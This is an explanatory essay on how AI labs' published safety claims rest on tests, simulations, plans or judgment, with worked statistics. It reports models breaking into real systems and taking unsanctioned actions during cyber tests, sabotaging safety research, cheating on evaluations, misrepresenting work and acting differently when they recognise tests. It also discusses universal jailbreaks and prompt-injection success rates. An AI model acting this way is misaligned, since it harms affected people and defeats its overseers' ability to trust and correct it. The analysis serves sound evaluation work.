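# Labelling the evidence behind public AI safety claims

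## What a public AI safety claim is and what its evidential status means

Companies that build AI systems publish statements about how safe those systems are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publish long safety documents with their major releases and repeat the main points on launch pages and in blog posts. Regulators, business customers and journalists read these statements, usually with no way to run the tests themselves. Some statements report test results. Others are forecasts from a simulation, promises about safeguards that nobody has built yet, or the opinion of the company's staff after weighing the evidence. The wording often doesn't show which kind of statement the reader is looking at.

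Suppose a company releases an AI agent, Larkspur, which handles email and files for office workers. Its launch page carries three sentences:

- Larkspur ignores malicious instructions hidden in web pages.
- Larkspur stays within the permissions its users give it.
- Larkspur's monitor stops unauthorised activity before it does any damage.

The claim about malicious instructions comes from a test in which staff planted 2,000 of them in web pages and the release version obeyed nine. The claim about permissions is a forecast, because nobody has yet observed Larkspur working in an office. Engineers took 50,000 old conversations with the company's previous agent, had Larkspur write the next step in each, and counted how often it exceeded its permissions. The monitor does not exist yet, but the company plans to ship it in the spring. All three sentences are in the present tense without hedges, and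 without asking the company, readers can't tell which describes a test result, which a forecast and which a plan.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary for the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, somewhat resembles the Larkspur page. In one heading, OpenAI states without qualification that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably behaves as its developers and users intend. Beneath it, OpenAI cites a suite of tests and then a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. In another heading, OpenAI says it is "deploying" a monitor for misbehaviour, but in the text below it says the monitor has already been added. OpenAI does use the words "simulation" and "offline tests" in the body text, which is more than the Larkspur page offers. But someone who reads only the headings sees seven statements in the same tone.

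### Safety claims and the four statuses

A safety claim is a public statement that a system, a safeguard or a company practice keeps some risk below some level, though the level often goes unstated. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptive statements, such as a model's score on a benchmark, from normative ones, which assert that the model is safe enough or that its safeguards suffice. Under its rule, a score becomes a safety claim once it is used to argue for a release, for a danger threshold not having been reached, or for the adequacy of a safeguard. The rule is meant for papers at a machine-learning conference, but it also works for launch pages. For example, a 94% refusal rate is a measurement when reported by itself, but becomes a safety claim when it appears in a paragraph explaining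 why the model is ready for the public.

The evidential status of a claim is the kind of support it has. Four kinds cover most of what AI companies publish.

| Status | What stands behind the claim | The Larkspur claim, worded to match |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Someone observed it in a test of a named system version and configuration, or in real use | "The release version obeyed 9 of 2,000 hidden instructions in our test." |
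| Simulated | Someone inferred it from an artificial stand-in for real use, such as replayed conversations or a staged scenario | "Replayed conversations suggest that Larkspur will rarely exceed its permissions." |
| Planned | A safeguard, test or action that does not yet exist or has not yet happened | "We intend to add a monitor in the spring." |
| Judged | People weighed several pieces of evidence and drew a conclusion | "We rate the risk of a serious data leak as low." |

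All four appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full document behind the short overview. The demonstrated result comes from a test in which the security firm Gray Swan attacked a version of Astra, with its safeguards switched on, using a set of 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation used 54,218 past tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Engineers held each earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the software tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The plan is to share more about OpenAI's monitoring and deployment practices "in the future", with no date given. OpenAI also describes the overall prevalence of overreaching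 behaviour in the simulation as "very low". This is a judgment, because the passage gives no cut-off between "very low" and "low".

The Codex simulation also shows the difference between demonstrated and simulated claims. The claim that the monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 replayed turns is demonstrated, because it reports an observation. The claim that Astra will misbehave about half as often as Sol when OpenAI's engineers use it is simulated, because it is inferred from the replay. Evidential status therefore belongs to each claim, since one experiment can support both kinds. OpenAI cautions in the card that the replay is more a signal about use inside the company than a direct measure of safety outside it.

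Many of the more important claims combine different kinds of support. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just over the 0.80 at which Anthropic considers a score notable. Experts in biology and chemistry also rated how much the model had helped them plan an attack. Anthropic considered these findings alongside the protections it applies and concluded that the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "low, but still not negligible". Although the scores are demonstrated, the conclusion is judged, and would be however many test results supported it, because people had to weigh the evidence to reach it.

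Researchers who build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, sort evidence another way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups it by method. Its categories include empirical evidence from testing or user studies, comparative evidence from benchmarks, and mechanistic evidence that explains a model's behaviour. A replay of old conversations and a month of real use could both count as empirical under this scheme, though the difference between them is much of what matters to someone reading a launch page.

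### Status is separate from truth, confidence and independence

A claim's evidential status indicates what kind of thing could go wrong with it. A test might have a faulty setup, and a plan might be affected by a change of budget. Even a demonstrated claim can be false. OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs. A planned safeguard may arrive on schedule and work perfectly, and an expert's judgment may be better than the benchmark that contradicted it.

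A claim's evidential status also doesn't depend on how sure the author is. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and adds that it holds this view "with some uncertainty". Fourteen pages later, Anthropic writes, "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross" the threshold. Both sentences report the same judgment, but the second expresses more confidence.

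A claim's evidential status is also separate from who did the checking, though people confuse the two too often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out malicious acts, including attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute is independent of OpenAI, but its finding is still simulated as evidence of real-world conduct, because other AI models faked every tool and website, which the institute listed as a limitation. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card in-house, yet many of those findings are demonstrated. Using an outside tester removes one reason for doubt, the developer's interest in the answer, but doesn't make a staged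 scenario any more like a real office.

The evidence also has to fit the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces this to what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The guide deals mainly with capability claims, such as when a company tests a model on multiple-choice science questions and then advertises "reasoning". Safety claims can fail in the same way. If a model resists every one of 1,810 known attacks, "demonstrated" is the correct label for that result, even if a new kind of attack succeeds the next day.

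### The documents that carry safety claims

The oldest of these documents is the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a record of one to two pages to accompany any released machine-learning model. The template covered the model's version, its intended and excluded uses, the test data, the results and caveats. It called for results broken down by group because the main concern was uneven performance. Commercial face recognition had failed for darker-skinned women, and users found out only after companies had put the systems to work. The two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

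That format suited later models poorly because, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Labs began to publish system cards instead, which are longer release documents that cover a model, its safeguards and its safety tests. The lab's own staff write the card, and it normally appears on the day of release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

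A document's name doesn't reliably show whether it covers a model or a whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies often put "model card" on documents that discuss whole systems, and "system card" on documents that discuss models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier alongside system cards and their addenda. Google DeepMind has kept the older name, "model card", but split the content between documents. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, describes a short model card for Gemini 3 Pro which states that the model reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, the danger thresholds in its safety policy. Readers have to open a separate report to learn what the levels are and how Google tested for them.

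A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab presents its argument for how much risk its models pose overall. Anthropic tried the format in a 2025 pilot and now publishes such reports regularly under its own policy. They are published on a different schedule from system cards. The August 2026 report covers all of Anthropic's models as of July 15, and the September system card then explains whether the new model changes that assessment. The headline conclusions are judgments. For example, Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

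Both rest on the safety framework, a lab's published policy that sets out capability thresholds and what the lab will do when they are reached. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. Senior staff write these frameworks ahead of the models they govern and revise them from time to time. Much of the content is therefore planned, meaning that it describes what the company will do if something happens.

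Vendor pages, which include launch announcements, product pages and blog posts, reach the most people and give the least detail. They also shift quickly between claims with different evidential statuses. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. In the next sentence, it inferred that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. The inference is sensible, but the reported test was of a different configuration. In a post shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards "would have prevented" the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved severely during cybersecurity testing. OpenAI supported this counterfactual claim with retrospective testing.

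### How labs signal status today

No major lab appears to tag its individual claims by evidential status. There are no such tags in the summary and alignment chapters of the Astra card or in the summary and weapons-risk chapters of Anthropic's card. Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found scorecards, threshold statements, charts and capability labels, but these classify a model or a risk, not the support for a given sentence. The closest thing to a tag may be the numbering of claims in the sabotage argument of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Critics can use the numbers to identify the claim they dispute, but the heading "Claim 1: Prior expectations" doesn't show how much of that claim rests on tests.

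Readers have to infer status from other cues. The verb can help, since "we find" usually introduces a result and "we judge" or "we believe" an opinion. The result's place in the document can also help. The Codex replay, for example, has its own section in the Astra card, with the word "simulation" in the title. Often a single sentence near the front sets a default for everything after it. OpenAI states in its card for GPT-5.5 that results come from tests in an offline setting "except where noted", and that it generally treats them as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a variant that uses more computing power per answer. Anthropic's default is the final version of the model unless the card specifies otherwise. The card makes an exception in its weapons chapter, where the experts generally worked with an earlier version that had its harmlessness safeguards removed. A reader who skipped the introduction,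 or who followed a link to one chart, could miss any of this.

Labs can do better within the present format, as Anthropic did in one case in its card. Mythos 5.1 was tested on whether it could run a political or social influence campaign, and it scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its manipulation thresholds. Anthropic came very close to giving this one finding a status label when it classified the result as inconclusive, explaining that the targets were simulated people and that the test appeared too easy to separate strong models.

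A sentence quoted elsewhere loses its caveats and section heading. Samadi makes this point about the scorecard for GPT-4o, saying that people remember OpenAI's overall risk rating of medium but forget the method that produced it. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a short explainer, recommends that a system card separate conclusions the lab has tested directly from those it bases on assumptions about the design, and say which questions are still open. Reporting checklists in medicine have included similar requirements for clinical trials for decades.

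### Why labels matter to readers outside the lab

A missing label matters because outsiders can rarely examine the test data themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that when companies summarize red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, they almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold. For general conclusions such as "low risk to critical infrastructure", the researchers describe the methodology as typically vague and the testers as internal. They call this pattern an evidential inversion, because the claims with the largest consequences tend to be the hardest to reproduce.

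Some of this secrecy has good reasons, and the labs openly reserve the right to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the passage in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to redact or summarise what it discloses, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic gives similar grounds for cutting text from its risk reports. As a result, some outside reviewers see material that the public does not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the nonprofit evaluator examined part of Anthropic's February report in a version that included five passages missing from the public text. METR also had a supplement with an internal review, some monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey.

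A status label would require labs to disclose very little. A company can say that a claim rests on replayed conversations without releasing them, and it can mark a safeguard as planned without explaining how it will work. Outsiders could not verify a claim from its label, but the label would narrow down what to ask for: the version and protocol of a test, the realism of a simulation, the delivery date of a plan, or the names and reasoning of the people behind a rating. Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further than labelling. If a lab cannot show its evidence even to reviewers sworn to confidentiality, they would allow the claim as context but not as grounds for calling a model safe to release.

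## Claims based on tests of the model

A lab can test the same behaviour in several honest ways and get very different numbers. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported how Fable 5 handles suicide and self-harm. The model's replies to single messages suggesting that someone might be at risk were harmless 99.34% of the time. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it responded appropriately throughout in only 58% of cases. That figure was 96% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, where the model is steered by standing instructions called a system prompt.

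A reader needs eight details to interpret a demonstrated claim: the model version, whether the safeguards were on, the test set, the metric, the effort spent eliciting the capability, the comparison group, the pass mark and the uncertainty. STREAM, a reporting standard for AI evaluations, covers much of the same information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the flagship model Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna, supplies many of these details and shows why they matter.

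### Eight details that change what a result means

Labs often test versions of a model that they don't release. Anthropic tested a variant of Mythos 5 with reduced harmlessness training on a simulated voter-suppression campaign, and it met 67.1% of the success criteria. The fully trained model refused essentially from the first turn. Quoting the 67.1% without naming the variant makes the released model sound willing to do this work. Reporting only the refusal, however, hides an ability that might resurface if an attacker got around the training.

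Safeguards can affect a test result as much as the model does. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content without the classifiers and monitors that surround the model in its products, to check the model's own behaviour. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against prompt injections (hidden malicious instructions) both with and without safeguards. In a web browser, 29.7% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 6.5% with the ones then in use. An updated set brought the rate to zero, but Anthropic was still planning to deploy it, so that result is demonstrated for a planned product.

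The choice of test set can raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI built its main content tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 5% failure rate on these tests would not mean that 5% of ordinary chats go wrong. OpenAI estimates everyday rates separately, by replaying past conversations. For its test of gender stereotyping, it chose prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic and divided the result by ten before publishing it. The published score is therefore an inference about ordinary use, and only the undivided score was demonstrated. Easy test sets make a model look safer than it is. Michael Riegler of Simula, a Norwegian research institute, argues that testing single questions has this effect, and the gap between 99.34% and 58% for Fable 5 is consistent with his argument.

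Two metrics can give conflicting results about whether a safeguard helped. Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan to attempt prompt injections in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With safeguards on, the share of successful attempts against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Anthropic found that the rise was indistinguishable from chance, so neither figure shows that the safeguards did much. According to OpenAI, Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that its score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating, and METR did not consider the result a robust measurement.

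A low score on a dangerous task may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with a pass mark of 80%. The earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking had a raw score of 65%, which rose to 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The raw score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, but it may have just refused to share it.

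Results also depend on how much effort the attacker makes. Anthropic reported that, on another Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack on the first attempt was 0.1% for Mythos 5 and for two older models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts, it was 4.8% for Mythos 5, 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. A page that gave only the first-attempt figure would make the three models look equally safe.

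Whether a test result looks good depends on what it is compared with. In the browser test, the deployed safeguards blocked nearly four-fifths of the attacks that had succeeded against Mythos 5 without them. But the attack success rate was still 6.5%, 13 times the rate for Opus 4.8 with equivalent safeguards. Comparisons across documents can also mislead. OpenAI takes its figures for older models from recent snapshots, and cautions that these figures may differ from those it published at launch. A reader who compares the GPT-5.6 card with an older one could therefore mistake a change in the old model, or in the grading, for progress in the new one.

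Without a pass mark, a reader can't tell whether a score is reassuring. Sol scored 43.5% and 48.0% on two of OpenAI's tests of fixing faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI had set the marks at 54% and 36.4%, the 80th percentile among the scientists who took each test, so the first score was below its mark and the second was above. The second mark is based on only 12 scientists, so it depends on the scores of one or two of them. Other marks are based on opinion. OpenAI "preliminarily" chose a correlation of 0.600, on expert guidance, as the mark for predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble properly, and Sol reached 0.529. That score is demonstrated, but the claim that it is low enough is partly judged.

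Some results are too uncertain to support a finding. The 58% for Fable 5 has a margin of error of 14 points either way, about what 50 conversations would give if this is a 95% interval. Mythos Preview scored 70%, with a margin of 13 points. The 12-point drop is smaller than either margin, though the rise to 96% on claude.ai is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI notes on one of its monitoring charts that each Sol data point rests on two to five positive cases, and calls the apparent decline "highly uncertain". It also labels its jailbreak results, which measure how well the model withstands prompts designed to defeat its refusals, "directional rather than definitive", because it is still changing the test. Those results can support a rough statement that Sol performs about as well as GPT-5.5, but not a ranking.

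### A perfect score on known attacks

OpenAI tested its models on known prompt injections delivered through connectors, which link a model to outside services. It then used stronger attacks, in largely the same format, on web search and function calling, where the model operates other software. The scores below measure how often the models resisted the attacks, so higher is better.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
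|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Sol's score of 1.000 reflects real progress. GPT-5.1 failed to resist more than a third of the connector attacks, while Sol resisted all of them, so it blocks methods that attackers already know. OpenAI can also use the test to detect regressions, since a later drop to 0.95 would show that something had broken.

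The score is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle the next attack. When the attacks became stronger, Sol's resistance fell to 0.910, so about one in eleven got through, and the cheaper Terra did better. GPT-5.5 had already reached 1.000 on connectors, so that test can no longer separate the best models. Even a score of 1.000 could include failures, because one failure in 2,000 or more attacks could disappear when the score is rounded to three decimals. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks beside the score.

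Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality that a tester has to infer. Resistance to a fixed list of attacks is a criterion, and "robust to prompt injection" is a construct. Inferring robustness from resistance to the listed attacks requires evidence about attacks that aren't on the list. On August 3, OpenAI added a test that provides this kind of evidence to the card, using GPT-Red, an AI model it had trained to discover new attack strategies.

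Anthropic warns in its card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". For Mythos 5, 0.1% of first attempts at prompt injection succeeded on the Gray Swan benchmark, while 29.7% of attempts succeeded in the browser test, where professional testers supplied the attacks. The tasks also differed, so the novelty of the attacks can't explain the whole gap.

### How much a clean run can rule out

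Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Therefore, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

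A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate near 0.3%. A system with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials about 5% of the time, and a system that fails once in 1,000 trials would do so about 37% of the time. If customers gave an agent a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. Supporting a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

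Anthropic's updated browser safeguards let no attack through in 129 scenarios, each allowing ten attempts. By the same arithmetic, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The bound is worth stating because a count of zero may not hold when conditions change. With an older model, Opus 4.8 running without extended reasoning, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios under the earlier safeguards and in one under the updated ones.

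The bound this rule gives depends heavily on what counts as an independent trial. In the coding test, Mythos Preview resisted all 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Treating these as 8,000 independent trials gives an upper bound of about 0.04%. But the attempts at one scenario share the same task, files and tools, so if the model handles the first safely, it will probably handle most of the rest safely too. Counting only the 40 scenarios gives a bound of about 7%, which is nearly 200 times higher.

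Attackers who adapt violate the assumption more completely. The rule applies to trials drawn at random from the same pool as future use, but attackers keep the attempts that nearly worked, alter them and try again. Once an attempt succeeds, they can reuse it and share it. If one phrasing in a million defeats a safeguard, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing it, but anyone who knows that phrasing can get past the safeguard almost every time.

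OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. With the best jailbreak it found, the model initially solved 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and further safeguards cut this to 0% "for this attack". The UK AI Security Institute then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

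In fairness to OpenAI, the institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers can't. Anthropic points out that its adaptive attackers get many attempts against a known target, while real ones risk detection. For claims about attackers, the time, access and number of attempts needed for a first success are therefore more informative than a failure rate. These measures would also suit OpenAI's stated aim, which is to make finding a universal jailbreak take considerable time and effort, since it accepts that some will probably exist for any model. The reported time, "often within hours", is an unfavourable result by that standard.

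### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

"We found no evidence of harm" describes the result of a search. That result is evidence of no harm only if the search would probably have found any harm that existed. Suppose a search detects a real problem with probability s and never raises a false alarm. By Bayes's rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the problem exists by 1 − s. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value if the search catches 90% of problems, but only to nine-tenths if it catches 10%.

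A search that finds no new problems is stronger evidence if it also finds the known ones, as Anthropic's search for security incidents shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known cases makes its result more credible than the first search's failure to find more. But four incidents, all from tests built by one partner, are little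 evidence that it would catch a different kind.

Evidence of no harm in one setting may not carry over to another. For the June card, the UK institute tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research on its own initiative and found that it didn't. In August the institute reported that the same model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. The two findings are consistent because the first covered only research sabotage, but it would have been wrong to summarise that finding as "no misaligned behaviour".

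Negative results about capability need the same care. OpenAI gave Sol several days and a lot of computing power to attack widely used, well-defended software. The model found promising weaknesses but never built a complete working attack on its own, which OpenAI counts as evidence against giving it the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". This evidence is stronger than a failed short test because the runs were long. But if the tests set only a lower bound on what the model can do, as OpenAI says, the result rules out the ability only to the extent that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

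Tests of a model's conduct have a further weakness, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell how far to discount a clean audit.

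### The CAISS analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A well-specified result can still mislead readers if a more reassuring statement comes before it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula criticised the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card for this after comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS studied the documents and did not test the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported safety regressions involving sabotage of safety research, prompt injection and self-harm, but did so quietly and beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers call this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

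Anthropic's own text supports part of the criticism. In its launch post, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic illustrates resistance to prompt injection with Mythos 5's record result on the Gray Swan benchmark and its results in coding and computer use, which fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The summary omits browser use, where Mythos 5 with its deployed safeguards did worse than both models. It also omits the sabotage finding. Anthropic does report the self-harm regressions there, and says that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them.

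Simula's summary also leaves out a condition that changes the meaning of its claim that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figures behind the claim, 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview, come from a test in which the UK institute placed each model in a session where sabotage had already begun. "Seven times more likely" sounds like a statement about ordinary research work, where the institute's comparable test found no sabotage at all. The institute still considered the increase noteworthy, because a model that slipped into bad behaviour in real use might persist in it.

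The self-harm scores alone are too imprecise to show that Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. The review by Anthropic's policy experts is better evidence. They judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall, partly because it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute.

Simula reports that the CAISS researchers also found regressions comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with rivals and about contamination, where test material has leaked into a model's training data.

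Anthropic does not appear to have answered CAISS publicly. Before publishing the card, Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that the chapter was fair and that it included, with figures, the regressions the model had found in those discussions. Anthropic considered this review broadly reasonable but slightly more positive than the model's own list of concerns justified. The review covered the alignment chapter, which begins on page 98, but much of CAISS's complaint is about what readers see before that page.

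## Claims based on simulations and staged scenarios

Before a model's release, nobody can observe how it treats the people who will use it, so labs infer this from tests on a stand-in for real use. The stand-in may be a conversation someone had with an older model, another AI model imitating a person or tool, or a situation researchers made up. Readers have to take different things on trust in each case.

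| Stand-in | What is real | What a claim about real use must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed use | The users' messages and their context | Future users will ask for similar things in similar settings |
| Simulated users or tools | The model's own words and actions | The imitation reacts as a person or a working system would |
| Invented scenarios | The model's own words and actions | Such situations occur, and the model would act the same way in a real one |

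### How OpenAI forecasts behaviour from old conversations

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used it to forecast how often Sol would produce disallowed content in ChatGPT:

1. Staff drew a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations with images or other media.
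2. They removed the final reply from each conversation and had Sol write a new one.
3. An automated grader labelled the new replies for each type of disallowed content.
4. They compared Sol's rates with those from a simulation of GPT-5.5.

Comparing two simulations cancels any error that affects both models equally, such as a grader that is too strict.

One resulting forecast is that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with Sol "would be graded as violating our harassment policy". This predicts the grader's verdicts, which OpenAI warns may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It covers the model without the safeguards around it. As with the Codex replay, the evidence shows only how many replies were flagged.

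Overall, OpenAI expected Sol to break its content rules about as often as GPT-5.5. Only two changes were statistically significant by its test. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two true rates were equal. It counted a change as significant when that probability was below 10%, and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories and no real changes, chance could produce two "significant" results on average, and the probability of at least one could be as high as 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A lenient test makes sense for catching regressions, because it is less likely to miss a real one, but it is a weaker basis for announcing improvements.

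OpenAI also estimated how closely its simulation matches reality. It simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with the rates in actual use. For two rates r₁ and r₂, the error factor is the larger divided by the smaller:

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The median factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting completed work.

A median error of 1.2 shows only that about half of the categories had errors of 1.2 or less. Errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4 and 21, for example, have a median of 1.2. OpenAI found that the larger errors were concentrated in the rarer categories, and harassment, at an estimated 8.6 in 100,000, is rare. Dividing and multiplying 8.6 by 1.2 gives a range of 7.2 to 10.3, but this is not a confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of cases, often 95%.

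The error factor compares GPT-5.5 with itself, so it also leaves out the uncertainty from any change in what people ask once a new model arrives. A small number of violations would add more uncertainty. If OpenAI had replayed 100,000 conversations and found nine violations, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 4 to 17 violations.

The same problem affects the forecasts of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reported a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty, where the model hides its doubts from the user. This change is much smaller than the median error factor of 1.5, so it is meaningful only if the simulation is wrong by nearly the same factor for both models.

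### Checking the forecasts

An outsider can judge a forecast more easily than most safety claims if the lab later publishes what happened. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it could not fairly check the forecasts from its GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed the simulation too much. It says it plans to make such checks a priority for future cards.

OpenAI's research paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, offers better evidence. In it, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and froze the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. They used a version of the simulation updated after GPT-5.4 came out, so this was not quite a forecast made before release. The simulation came closer to the real rates than an estimate based on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts in six of the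 nine categories where they could compare the two.

A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Many rates had barely moved, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful when rates change this much, but 11 categories is a small sample.

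The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the live product, which they say they have since addressed.

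Press coverage made the method sound more accurate than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that it predicted trends correctly 92% of the time. In the paper, that figure represents 12 correct predictions out of 13, and it covers only disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Including the categories of misaligned behaviour lowers it to 84%.

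Williams and colleagues point out that even an accurate replay, like any other finite test, will miss very rare failures. Old conversations also can't show how people will use tools that the old model didn't have.

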